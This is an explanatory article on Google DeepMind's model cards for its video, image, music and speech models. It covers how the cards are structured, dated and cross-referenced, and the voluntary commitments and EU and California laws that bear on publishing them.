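# Google DeepMind's model cards for Veo, Imagen and the image, video and audio variants of Gemini

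## What Google's media and audio model cards are

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, publishes a short document called a model card with most of the AI models it releases. The card summarises what the model does, how the laboratory built and tested it, where it falls short and what safety work went into it. By November 2026, the laboratory's index, *Model cards*, included fifteen entries for models that work with images, video, music or speech. Those models include Veo, which makes video, and the image generators that Google markets as Nano Banana.

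### Where model cards came from

The idea of model cards came largely from inside Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers attach a one-to-two-page record to every machine-learning model they release. Eight of the paper's nine authors gave Google addresses, and it appeared at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in January 2019. It was a response to cases in which people discovered a model's errors only once the model was in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation for such models, if there was any, gave buyers very little warning.

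The proposed card had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people, equipment or conditions that might change performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the quantitative results broken down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex together, because a good average can hide a bad result for some people. They accepted that developers might be unable to provide details of the training data, and that a card need not reveal proprietary techniques. Google still uses this leeway. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), for an image generator, describes the training dataset in a single sentence about "a large dataset comprising images, text, and associated annotations", though it then lists filtering steps.

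Other developers adopted model cards unevenly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, or how to make sense of a model's inner workings. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety keywords in the cards of models that anyone can download. The count depended more on the model's developer than on its popularity, and Google was among the developers whose cards used these keywords more densely. Keywords are a weak proxy for testing, and the finding concerns Google's downloadable models, not Veo or Nano Banana. Still, it suggests that the content of model cards depends more on each company's habits than on any shared standard.

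### The parts of a Google card

Google has regrouped the nine sections into six. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) is a convenient example because it has all six and is only four pages long.

A card opens with model information: a description, the inputs and outputs, and the architecture (the general design of the network). The model data section then covers the training material and how Google filtered it. Google trained Veo 3 on audio, video and images, with text captions it produced with the help of its Gemini models. The next section, "Implementation and Sustainability", covers chips and software. Its text about Google's own processors is nearly the same from card to card, so a reader in a hurry can skip it.

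The "Evaluation" section covers quality rather than safety. For Veo 3, human raters compared its clips with those of rival systems such as Kling 2.0 and OpenAI's Sora, using benchmark sets from Meta with 1,003 prompts for video and 527 for video with sound. The last section, "Ethics and Safety", covers the safety work and follows a section on intended usage and limitations.

In this part of the card, Google DeepMind describes four kinds of check. Staff ran development evaluations to track and improve the model as they built it. A group outside the development team built and ran assurance evaluations for governance and independent review. Specialist teams tried to make the model fail. Finally, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed the results and decided on release. This part also includes the findings, the risks Google identified and the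 safeguards it applied.

Google DeepMind's cards contain very little of the breakdown by group that the 2018 paper asked for. The paper's two sample cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Such models are right or wrong about each item, so a developer can count errors for each group. A video generator has no correct answer to compare with, which probably explains some of the change but not all of it, since a developer can still count the people from each group in a set of generated clips. In the Veo 3 card, Google DeepMind says the model appears to skew towards lighter skin tones when a prompt does not specify race, but gives no rate.

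### Dedicated generators and Gemini variants

Veo, Imagen and Lyria are dedicated generators. Veo 3 turns a text prompt or an image into video with sound, Imagen 4 makes pictures, and Lyria 3, described in Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), makes music and lyrics from text. All three use latent diffusion. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture, clip or sound by removing a little noise at each of many steps. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed numerical version of the media instead of the pixels or the sound wave.

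The other models are variants of Gemini, Google's general-purpose family. Google develops an existing Gemini model for one kind of output and releases the result separately. Image output was still experimental in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* card, last updated in April 2025. Google released the first Nano Banana that August and Nano Banana Pro in November, according to Raisinghani's *Nano Banana 2* (2026), which announced their successor. The cards for these three models use their formal names: the first Nano Banana is Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Nano Banana Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Image, and Nano Banana 2 is Gemini 3.1 Flash Image.

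Gemini Omni generates video and can also edit existing clips through conversation. Among the audio variants, Live models hold spoken conversations, Live Translate interprets speech as people talk, and text-to-speech models read text aloud. Most of the audio models handle native audio, meaning the model itself takes in or produces speech without separate transcription software. Transcribe turns speech into text, but Google still groups it with the audio models.

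Google makes the same distinction between the two kinds of model. Its index lists Omni, Nano Banana and the audio models under "Gemini", and Veo, Imagen and Lyria under "Generative models". Google DeepMind's product page *Nano Banana* describes the image models as "built on Gemini", while its menu lists Veo and Lyria as "Specialized models".

The dedicated group is shrinking. Google announced in Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, a guide for app developers, that all Imagen models would shut down on 24 June 2026 and named Gemini image models as replacements. A 15 June notice, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) copied from Google's developer changelog, gave a later date of 17 August for Imagen 4 and a date of 30 June for Veo 3. Whichever Imagen date held, developers who want to generate images with Google's models now have to use a Gemini variant and read a different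 kind of model card.

### Cards that stand alone and cards that point elsewhere

Readers can understand the Veo 3 and Imagen 4 cards on their own, but the cards for Gemini variants often consist largely of references to other cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the card for a model that holds spoken conversations, is an extreme case. Google refers the reader to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture, training data, hardware, software, known limitations, acceptable uses, and risks and mitigations. The material specific to Flash Live is mostly a description, some benchmark scores, a general account of the safety evaluations and a paragraph on severe risks.

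Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the card for Nano Banana 2, is fuller. It lists weaknesses specific to the model, including blurry small text, characters that change between the input picture and the output, and confusion of left and right. Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for architecture, data and further safety detail. Gemini 3 Flash is itself based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), so readers need three documents to trace Nano Banana 2 back to its origins. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* follows the same pattern with a different base model.

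The May 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) is an exception to this pattern. It describes the architecture (a transformer, the network design behind most language models) and the training data directly, much as the Veo 3 card does, and names no base model.

| Model | Output | Architecture and training data | Known limitations | Risks and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
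| Veo 3 | Video with sound | In the card | In the card | In the card |
| Imagen 4 | Images | In the card | In the card | In the card |
| Lyria 3 | Music, lyrics | In the card | None listed | In the card |
| Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | Video with sound | In the card | In the card | In the card |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Images, text | Gemini 3 Flash card | In the card | In the card, with more in the Gemini 3 Flash card |
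| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Speech, text | Gemini 3 Pro card | Gemini 3 Pro card | Gemini 3 Pro card |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio | Speech, text | Gemini 3 Pro card | Partly in the card, partly in the Gemini 3 Pro card | Gemini 3 Pro card |

Pointers are reasonable when a variant shares its design and training data with a base model, because repeating the description adds nothing and gives Google more text to keep correct. The case is weaker for limitations and safety, because speech models can fail in ways that text models cannot. In *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), Google DeepMind includes a pointer to Gemini 3 Pro but also warns that the translator's voice may shift after a long pause, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. The Flash Live card has the pointer but no such addition.

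### Safety terms

In red teaming, testers try to make a model fail or break its rules. The testers are usually people, and for Veo 3 Google used specialists from inside and outside the company. For Omni Flash, Google DeepMind also reports automated red teaming, which can try far more attacks than people can.

A content-safety evaluation measures how often a model produces material that its developer's policies forbid. Google's policies for Gemini models cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Google lists the same six categories in the card for an image generator and the card for a voice model.

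SynthID is Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated media. It lets people with the right detector check whether media came from a Google model, but it does not stop anyone from making a harmful picture or clip. According to Firebase, Gemini image models always add the watermark.

The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google DeepMind's policy for severe risks from its most capable models. Google DeepMind describes it as a set of protocols for detecting when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and for having a plan ready when one does. The September 2025 version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. In each of these areas, the framework defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose severe risk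 without added safeguards. A model reaches one of these levels if it gives people with modest resources enough help with weapons of mass destruction to cause severe additional harm.

OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, at which OpenAI must have safeguards in place.

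OpenAI usually publishes its safety findings in a system card, a longer document on a model or product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces the concept to Meta, which argued that risk arises from the whole system of data, model and product, not just the model. When OpenAI gives an existing model a new modality (a kind of input or output, such as images or speech), it may write an addendum that extends the earlier system card to the new feature, as it did when GPT-4o gained image generation in March 2025. An addendum serves much the same purpose as one of Google's variant cards, since both rely on an earlier document for whatever they leave out.

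### What to ask of a card

A reader of any of these cards wants to know what Google tested, what it found, and whether it assessed severe risks.

The cards describe the kinds of test more fully than what the tests contained. The Imagen 4 card does list some subjects, with violence, hate and sexualised imagery in the development evaluations and child safety and representation in the assurance evaluations. It doesn't give the number of prompts or testers for either set.

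The cards give precise results for quality. In its model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google DeepMind gives the model an Elo score of 1073, plus or minus 5, for overall preference, against 942 for the original Nano Banana. Elo scores are computed from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The same card has no figure for safety, though Google publishes safety figures for some of its general models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for example, reports scores from automated safety tests as percentage changes from the previous model.

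The cards differ most in how they cover severe risks. The Veo 3 card has one sentence on weapons, cybersecurity and self-replication. The Imagen 4 and Lyria 3 cards do not mention severe risks, so readers can't tell whether Google tested for them. For Flash Live, Google DeepMind relies on its evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning that if the more capable model did not reach a critical capability level (CCL), the less capable one is unlikely to. Readers have to look for the evidence in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card.

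## Finding the card that covers a release and checking its date

Anyone who wants Google's findings on a particular model needs the right card, and the right version of it. The search has five steps:

1. Find the model in Google DeepMind's index of cards and note the date beside it.
2. Identify the exact version in use, by its model code if possible.
3. Open the card as a web page and as a PDF.
4. List the other cards that it refers to, with their dates.
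5. Compare the date of the card's earliest version with the day the public could first use the model.

A card can be hard to find because the index doesn't name models consistently. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind listed Nano Banana 2.1 under its product name but the four earlier Nano Banana models only under their formal Gemini names, so a text search of the index for "Nano Banana" found one card out of five. Product pages can help match the two names. For example, the title of Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana 2 Lite* pairs that name with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image.

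The second step matters because Google often offers several versions of a model at once. On its developer page for Omni Flash, Google DeepMind lists two model codes, "gemini-omni-1.1-flash" for the stable version and "gemini-omni-flash-preview" for the earlier preview. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* adds a third, "gemini-omni-1.1-flash-preview". Google can also redirect a code to a different model. According to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory entry that draws on Google's changelog, Google planned to send requests for Omni 1.1 Flash to Omni 1.2 Flash from 3 December 2026. A developer who kept the same code would then be using a model with a different card.

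Some developer pages link directly to the model card. Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* has the link in its table of specifications, but *Gemini 2.5 Flash Live Preview*, the page for an older speech model, doesn't have one.

A model card's web page and PDF can differ, so it is useful to check both. Google DeepMind's web page for Omni Flash gives the publication date as 19 May 2026, but the PDF, *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), gives only "May 2026". The PDF for Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), also gives only the month, which is too imprecise for measuring a gap in days. However, a saved PDF stays the same when Google revises the web page. The links are also worth checking, because the Omni Flash PDF links to Google's frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro without naming it in the text.

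The list of other cards can get long. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for more on limitations and acceptable use. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card for architecture and training data, and that card leads to Gemini 3 Pro, as the references for Nano Banana 2 also do. A reader tracing an image or speech model based on Gemini 3.6 Flash back to its origins would have to open five cards. The index dates the oldest of them to November 2025 and the Gemini 3.6 Flash card to July 2026, so part of the new model's documentation could be eight months older than its base model.

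### The media and audio cards in the index

The table lists the fifteen media and audio entries as of late November 2026. "Index only" means that the card's title and date come from the index and its text has not been checked.

| Entry in the index | Output | Date in the index | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Video | 5 November 2026 | Index only |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | Images | 6 October 2026 | Index only |
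| Gemini 3.8 Audio (Live, Live Extended Thinking, Flash TTS, Flash-Lite TTS) | Speech | 24 September 2026 | Index only |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Video | 27 August 2026 | Index, and card of 19 May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live) | Speech, text | 26 August 2026 | Index and card |
| Lyria 3.5 | Music | 29 July 2026 | Index only |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | Images | 30 June 2026 | Index and card |
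| Gemini 3.1 Flash Audio (Flash Live, TTS) | Speech | 15 April 2026 | Index, and Flash Live card of 26 March 2026 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | Video | 8 April 2026 | Index and card |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Images | 26 February 2026 | Index and card |
| Lyria 3 | Music | 18 February 2026 | Index and card |
| Veo 3 | Video | 13 January 2026 | Index, and card of 23 May 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | Images | 20 November 2025 | Index only |
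| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Text, images | 26 September 2025 | Index, and Gemini 2.5 Flash card of 26 June 2025 |
| Imagen 4 | Images | 20 May 2025 | Index and card |

The table leaves out the general card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, dated 15 April 2025, which also covers image output.

Google labels all of these dates "Updated", including Imagen 4's, which is the day the model launched. Each entry has only one date, so the date of a revision replaces the earlier one. The index therefore shows how recent a card is, but not reliably when it first appeared. Veo 3's date in the index is 238 days after the model's launch, although the first version of its card came out three days after the launch.

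### From release to card

When a model card is published late, the model's first users don't have its documentation. Where a commitment or law sets a deadline for the card, the gap between the model's release and the card's publication also shows whether Google met it. The evidence is enough to calculate this gap, or at least narrow it down, for eight models.

| Model | First public release | Card date | Gap |
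|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | December 2024 | 11 April 2025 | At least 101 days |
| Imagen 4 | 20 May 2025 | 20 May 2025 | 0 days |
| Veo 3 | 20 May 2025 | 23 May 2025 | 3 days |
| Veo 3.1 | 15 October 2025 | 13 January 2026, if that update added it | 90 days, on the same condition |
| Nano Banana 2 | 26 February 2026 | 26 February 2026 | 0 days |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 days |
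| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 27 August 2026 | 27 August 2026 (update to the Omni Flash card) | 0 days |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 5 November 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 0 days |

Veo 2 had the longest confirmed wait between release and model card. Google released it in December 2024, and Google's *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025) has a publication date of 11 April 2025. The wait was at least 101 days, counting from 31 December.

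Google also published a longer report, *Veo*, which describes the model's safety tests in more detail than the card does. The version now online probably didn't fill the gap. It has no date, but it links to a Google document published in February 2025 and to the Veo 2 card, so it can't be older than February 2025 and most likely appeared with the card or after it. Google may have published an earlier version without those links.

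A card's late publication also doesn't mean the model was tested late. In the same report, Google says it prepares internal model cards with critical performance and safety metrics to enable a release, and publishes external cards "on an ongoing basis". Google may therefore have had Veo 2's results in December, even though the public card appeared in April.

The gap between launch and card date was far shorter for the next two models. Google launched Imagen 4 and Veo 3 at its developer conference on 20 May 2025. The Imagen 4 card has the same date, and the Veo 3 card is dated 23 May.

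All four 2026 launches that can be checked have a card from the same day. Raisinghani announced Nano Banana 2 on 26 February, the date of its card. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI agents and video generation with Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reported the introduction of Gemini Omni on 19 May, and Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced that model on 5 November. This suggests that Google now prepares cards along with its launches, but three of the four launches are from the Omni family, so they can't show that the company does so for every voice or music model.

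Omni 1.1 Flash is less certain than the other cases. Google Cloud gives its release date as 27 August 2026, the day Google updated the Omni Flash card. Agentpedia, a guide for developers, describes the revised card as covering both models. If that is right, there was no gap between the model's release and its card, but Agentpedia is a secondary source and the only one for this claim.

The answer also depends on which release date is used. Subscribers could use Omni Flash on 19 May, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* dates the developer release to 30 June, so the card came out 42 days before developers got access. The first public release is the better starting point because people can misuse a video generator as soon as they can open it in an app.

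### One card for several models

Google often puts several models on one card, especially for audio. The Gemini 3.8 Audio entry, for example, covers four. These models share one date, even if Google released them at different times or added them to the card one by one.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had its own card on 26 March 2026. By 15 April, the index had a joint entry for Flash Live and a text-to-speech model. A reader who starts from the joint entry could easily conclude that the Flash Live card came out in April.

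The card for the first Nano Banana, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, is harder to date. The index has a joint card for this model and Gemini 2.5 Flash, updated on 26 September 2025. Google released the image model in August, but the index doesn't show whether the September update added it to the card or revised an existing section. Google's older PDF, *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), has only the general model in its title. It is dated 26 June, about two months before the image model's release, so it is the wrong document for checking Nano Banana.

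Gemini 3.5 Audio has the same problem with old PDFs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), a PDF from June 2026, covers only the translation model. The index entry, updated on 26 August, also covers Transcribe and Transcribe Live. Search engines can still return the June file, and nothing in its text indicates that a newer version exists. The best safeguard is to compare the date and list of models in the PDF with those in the index.

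### Revisions under the same title

Google revises cards without changing their titles, and the index doesn't list what changed. Veo 3 is the most consequential example. Google released Veo 3.1 on 15 October 2025, but the index has no Veo 3.1 entry, only Veo 3 and the later Veo 3.1 Lite. The original Veo 3 card, from May 2025, predates Veo 3.1. The update of 13 January 2026 could have added it, or an earlier revision could have, with its date now hidden by the January one. The card's title and date don't show whether either did.

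The uncertainty matters more for readers of the Lite model's card, because Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) reports that safety evaluations showed no regression from Veo 3.1. It gives no safety figures and refers readers to the Veo 3 card for the evaluation approach. Readers need the Veo 3.1 results to interpret that claim, and the Veo 3 card is the only place in the index where they might be. The Lite card does give figures for quality, but it compares Lite with another model, Veo 3.1 Fast. Lite won 54.6% of comparisons on 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% on 646 prompts that started from an image.

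Saved copies are the most reliable way to find out what a revision changed. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online documents, compared copies of a Gemini card from 14 August and 3 September 2026. The only difference was in the list of recent cards, where Gemini 3.8 Flash had replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image. A change to the page is therefore weak evidence that the card itself changed. To check for changes, a reader can save the web page and the PDF on the day of release and compare later versions with them line by line.

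Cards can also drop out of the list. The old site, as stored in November 2025, pointed readers to cards for Veo 2 and Imagen 3, with no mention of Veo 3 or Imagen 4. The current index lists the two newer models and omits the two older ones. The Veo 2 PDF is still available, so a model's absence from the current index doesn't prove that Google never published a card for it.

### Releases with no entry of their own

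Gemini 2.5 native audio, a speech model that developers can use through Google's API, has no separate entry. Google lists one version under the code "gemini-2.5-flash-native-audio-preview-12-2025". Google DeepMind (2026) did test two versions for quality, using them as baselines in the Flash Live card on a test whose written prompts it had converted to audio. Flash Live scored 90.8%, the December 2025 version scored 71.5%, and the September version scored 66.0%.

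Google has published capability scores for its native audio model, but the index has no dedicated card for it. The joint card for Gemini 2.5 Flash might discuss native audio, although its title mentions only the image model. Google also referred readers of the June 2025 card to the Gemini 2.5 technical report for more detail. A reader should check both documents before concluding that Google left its safety work undocumented.

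The index has no card under any heading for Genie 3, which generates interactive worlds, although the site menu above the *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card lists it among Google DeepMind's models. The missing entry doesn't show that Google skipped safety testing or that it has published nothing about safety elsewhere.

Supplementary documents are easy to miss because the index lists only the cards, not the files that go with them. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation*, for example, is a separate PDF on that model's test results and methods. Google ran one of the benchmarks, and the companies Artificial Analysis and Scale AI ran two more. A result that isn't in a card may be in an evaluation file, so it is worth looking for one.

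### Omni Flash's deferred results

The Omni Flash card came out on launch day, but without capability results. In the evaluation section, Google DeepMind said it would share them "when we roll out to developers and enterprise customers via APIs". The results were to cover five capabilities: making video with sound from text, from images and from reference material, editing video, and generating images. The card also gave no figures for its safety tests.

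Google met the condition, at least for a preview version, on 30 June 2026, when it opened Omni Flash to developers. The latest date for the card in the index is 27 August, 58 days later and 100 days after the original launch. Google could have revised the card in between without the index showing it, because the August date would have replaced any earlier one.

It is unclear whether the August version has the results, but the available evidence suggests that it doesn't. Agentpedia's guide lists the August update among its sources and says the card describes capabilities qualitatively, with no public benchmarks. But the guide's remark about missing scores refers to the launch, so its author may not have checked the revised evaluation section closely.

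The results could also be somewhere else. On its product page, Google DeepMind claims "exceptional results" for Omni Flash in video editing and in making video from text, images and references, which are four of the five capabilities for which results were promised. Results for the fifth, image generation, may not have been due yet, since Google Cloud lists images only as an input for Omni 1.1 Flash. A claim of exceptional results can't replace scores, a description of the test and the names of the models compared. Someone choosing a video model should treat the promised results as unconfirmed until they have read the August card and any evaluation file linked from the product page.

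## What commitments and laws require of these cards

Whether Google had to publish the missing Omni Flash results, or any card at all, depends on which commitments and laws apply to the model. As of late 2026, no law clearly requires a public card for a dedicated generator such as Veo. The White House commitments of 2023 probably cover Veo, but they are voluntary and have no deadline. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a safety document for the largest general-purpose models. This requirement could apply to some Gemini variants, depending on how much computing power Google used to train them.

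### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, Google and several other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The sixth was to publish reports on all significant new models that they release to the public and that fall within the commitments' scope. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) says a report should include the safety evaluations conducted, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It does not say when a report must be published.

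The scope clause limits the commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2. The American think tank CNAS (2023) read the clause as excluding systems with a narrower purpose than GPT-4. That reading is hard to reconcile with the mention of DALL-E 2, which only makes images.

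It is less clear whether the frontier is fixed at July 2023 or moves as new models are released. If it is fixed, an image model only has to beat DALL-E 2, and Imagen 4 almost certainly does. If it moves, a model has to beat every rival available at its release. Google might then have to report on its best image generator but not on a cheaper one such as Nano Banana 2 Lite. The clause also lists no video, music or speech models. Since the listed models are only examples, the natural comparison for Veo 3 would be other video generators, but the clause doesn't specify this.

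The fifth commitment covers watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images. It exempts the default voices of AI assistants, so it would apply to a realistic Veo clip but not necessarily to a Gemini Live model's standard voice.

The companies intended all of their promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Google could argue that the newer laws in California and the EU have replaced some of these promises, but that argument would be weak for fairness and bias, because neither law requires a public report on those subjects for every model it covers.

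### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Google also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. Veo, Imagen and Lyria don't fit that definition well, however good their output is. A leading Gemini model does, but a smaller variant may not be advanced enough.

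The signatories promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. Under paragraph VII, they agreed to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. Under paragraph VIII, they agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risk. They also reaffirmed the practice of publicly reporting capabilities and limitations. They had to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France, but the text sets no deadline for reports on individual models. It also does not mention model cards or define deployment.

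### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

These omissions mattered in 2025. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, without a card. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was delayed because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish one at the model's production launch. But TIME reported that Google had already made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

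Google published a short card 22 days after the release and a 17-page version after 34 days, on 28 April. In the longer version, Google gave details of specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, argues that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever its label. The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and name who outside the company tested each model and when.

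Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also tested the model, and that the institute had received access only after the release.

The parliamentarians had good reason to reject the "experimental" label, since a product open to hundreds of millions of people carries the same risks whatever it is called. It is harder to show that Google broke a specific term. The Seoul text requires a risk assessment before deployment, which Google said it had done, and leaves companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The complaint about paragraph VIII is stronger, because Google had promised to explain the role of outsiders but it took five months and a public letter before it named any of them.

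*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that critics had also cited the White House commitments. The sixth commitment refers to "public releases" and makes no exception for experiments. It fits the case better than the Seoul text, though neither sets a deadline for a model's report.

The same argument could arise over the media models, because Google has released many of them as previews or experiments. If a card is due only at the production launch, Google could offer a video generator to the public for months before publishing its card.

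### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language (including speech) or turn text into images or video.

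The Commission accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range of uses than language models. It includes them because they can produce a wide range of visual material and so can be used for many different tasks. Veo, Imagen, Nano Banana and Gemini Omni all have these abilities.

A model can meet the compute threshold and still be too narrow to count as a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's examples include models trained only to transcribe speech, read text aloud, or make music from prompts and lyrics, even with 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Lyria 3 closely resembles the music example, so it is probably outside the rules.

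Google's text-to-speech and transcription models are variants of Gemini, so the rules would cover them, however narrow their purpose, if they were made by training Gemini further. For the Commission, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it general abilities. Later changes by the same company are part of that lifecycle and don't create a new model. Google would have to keep Gemini's existing documentation up to date but wouldn't need a separate set for each variant.

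The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

Most of the required documentation isn't public. The European Commission's *General FAQ* distinguishes three audiences:

| Audience | What the developer must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | Architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use | On request |
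| Companies that build products on the model | Intended tasks, acceptable use, technical specifications, integration needs and information about the data | Without waiting for a request |
| The public | A sufficiently detailed summary of the training content | Published for each model on the EU market |

The Act therefore doesn't require a public model card. The training summary could still help readers of the cards, particularly Imagen 4's, which has only one sentence on the dataset itself.

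Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most advanced models that could have a significant effect across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission expects this work to continue throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks before key decisions. Adding speech or video to a Gemini model could be one of those decisions, but the Commission doesn't list new modalities as a trigger for these checks.

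The Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments give businesses more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which would leave the general-purpose rules intact.

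Article 50 of the Act sets separate transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A voluntary code covers the marking of AI-generated content. For media generators, these rules affect watermarks such as SynthID more than they affect model cards.

### California's SB 53

California's law comes closest to requiring a model card. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. Under the law, a foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable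 to a wide range of tasks.

The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. For a Gemini model given extra training to speak, Google would therefore have to count the training of the underlying model as well.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, supported languages, output modalities, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would include Google, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and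 other steps they took under their safety framework. They may put all of this in a model card.

The law does not require benchmark scores, so even if it covers Omni Flash, Google could comply without the capability results it deferred. The law also does not require results on most of the harms people associate with media generators. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Sexual deepfakes and biased pictures are outside that definition.

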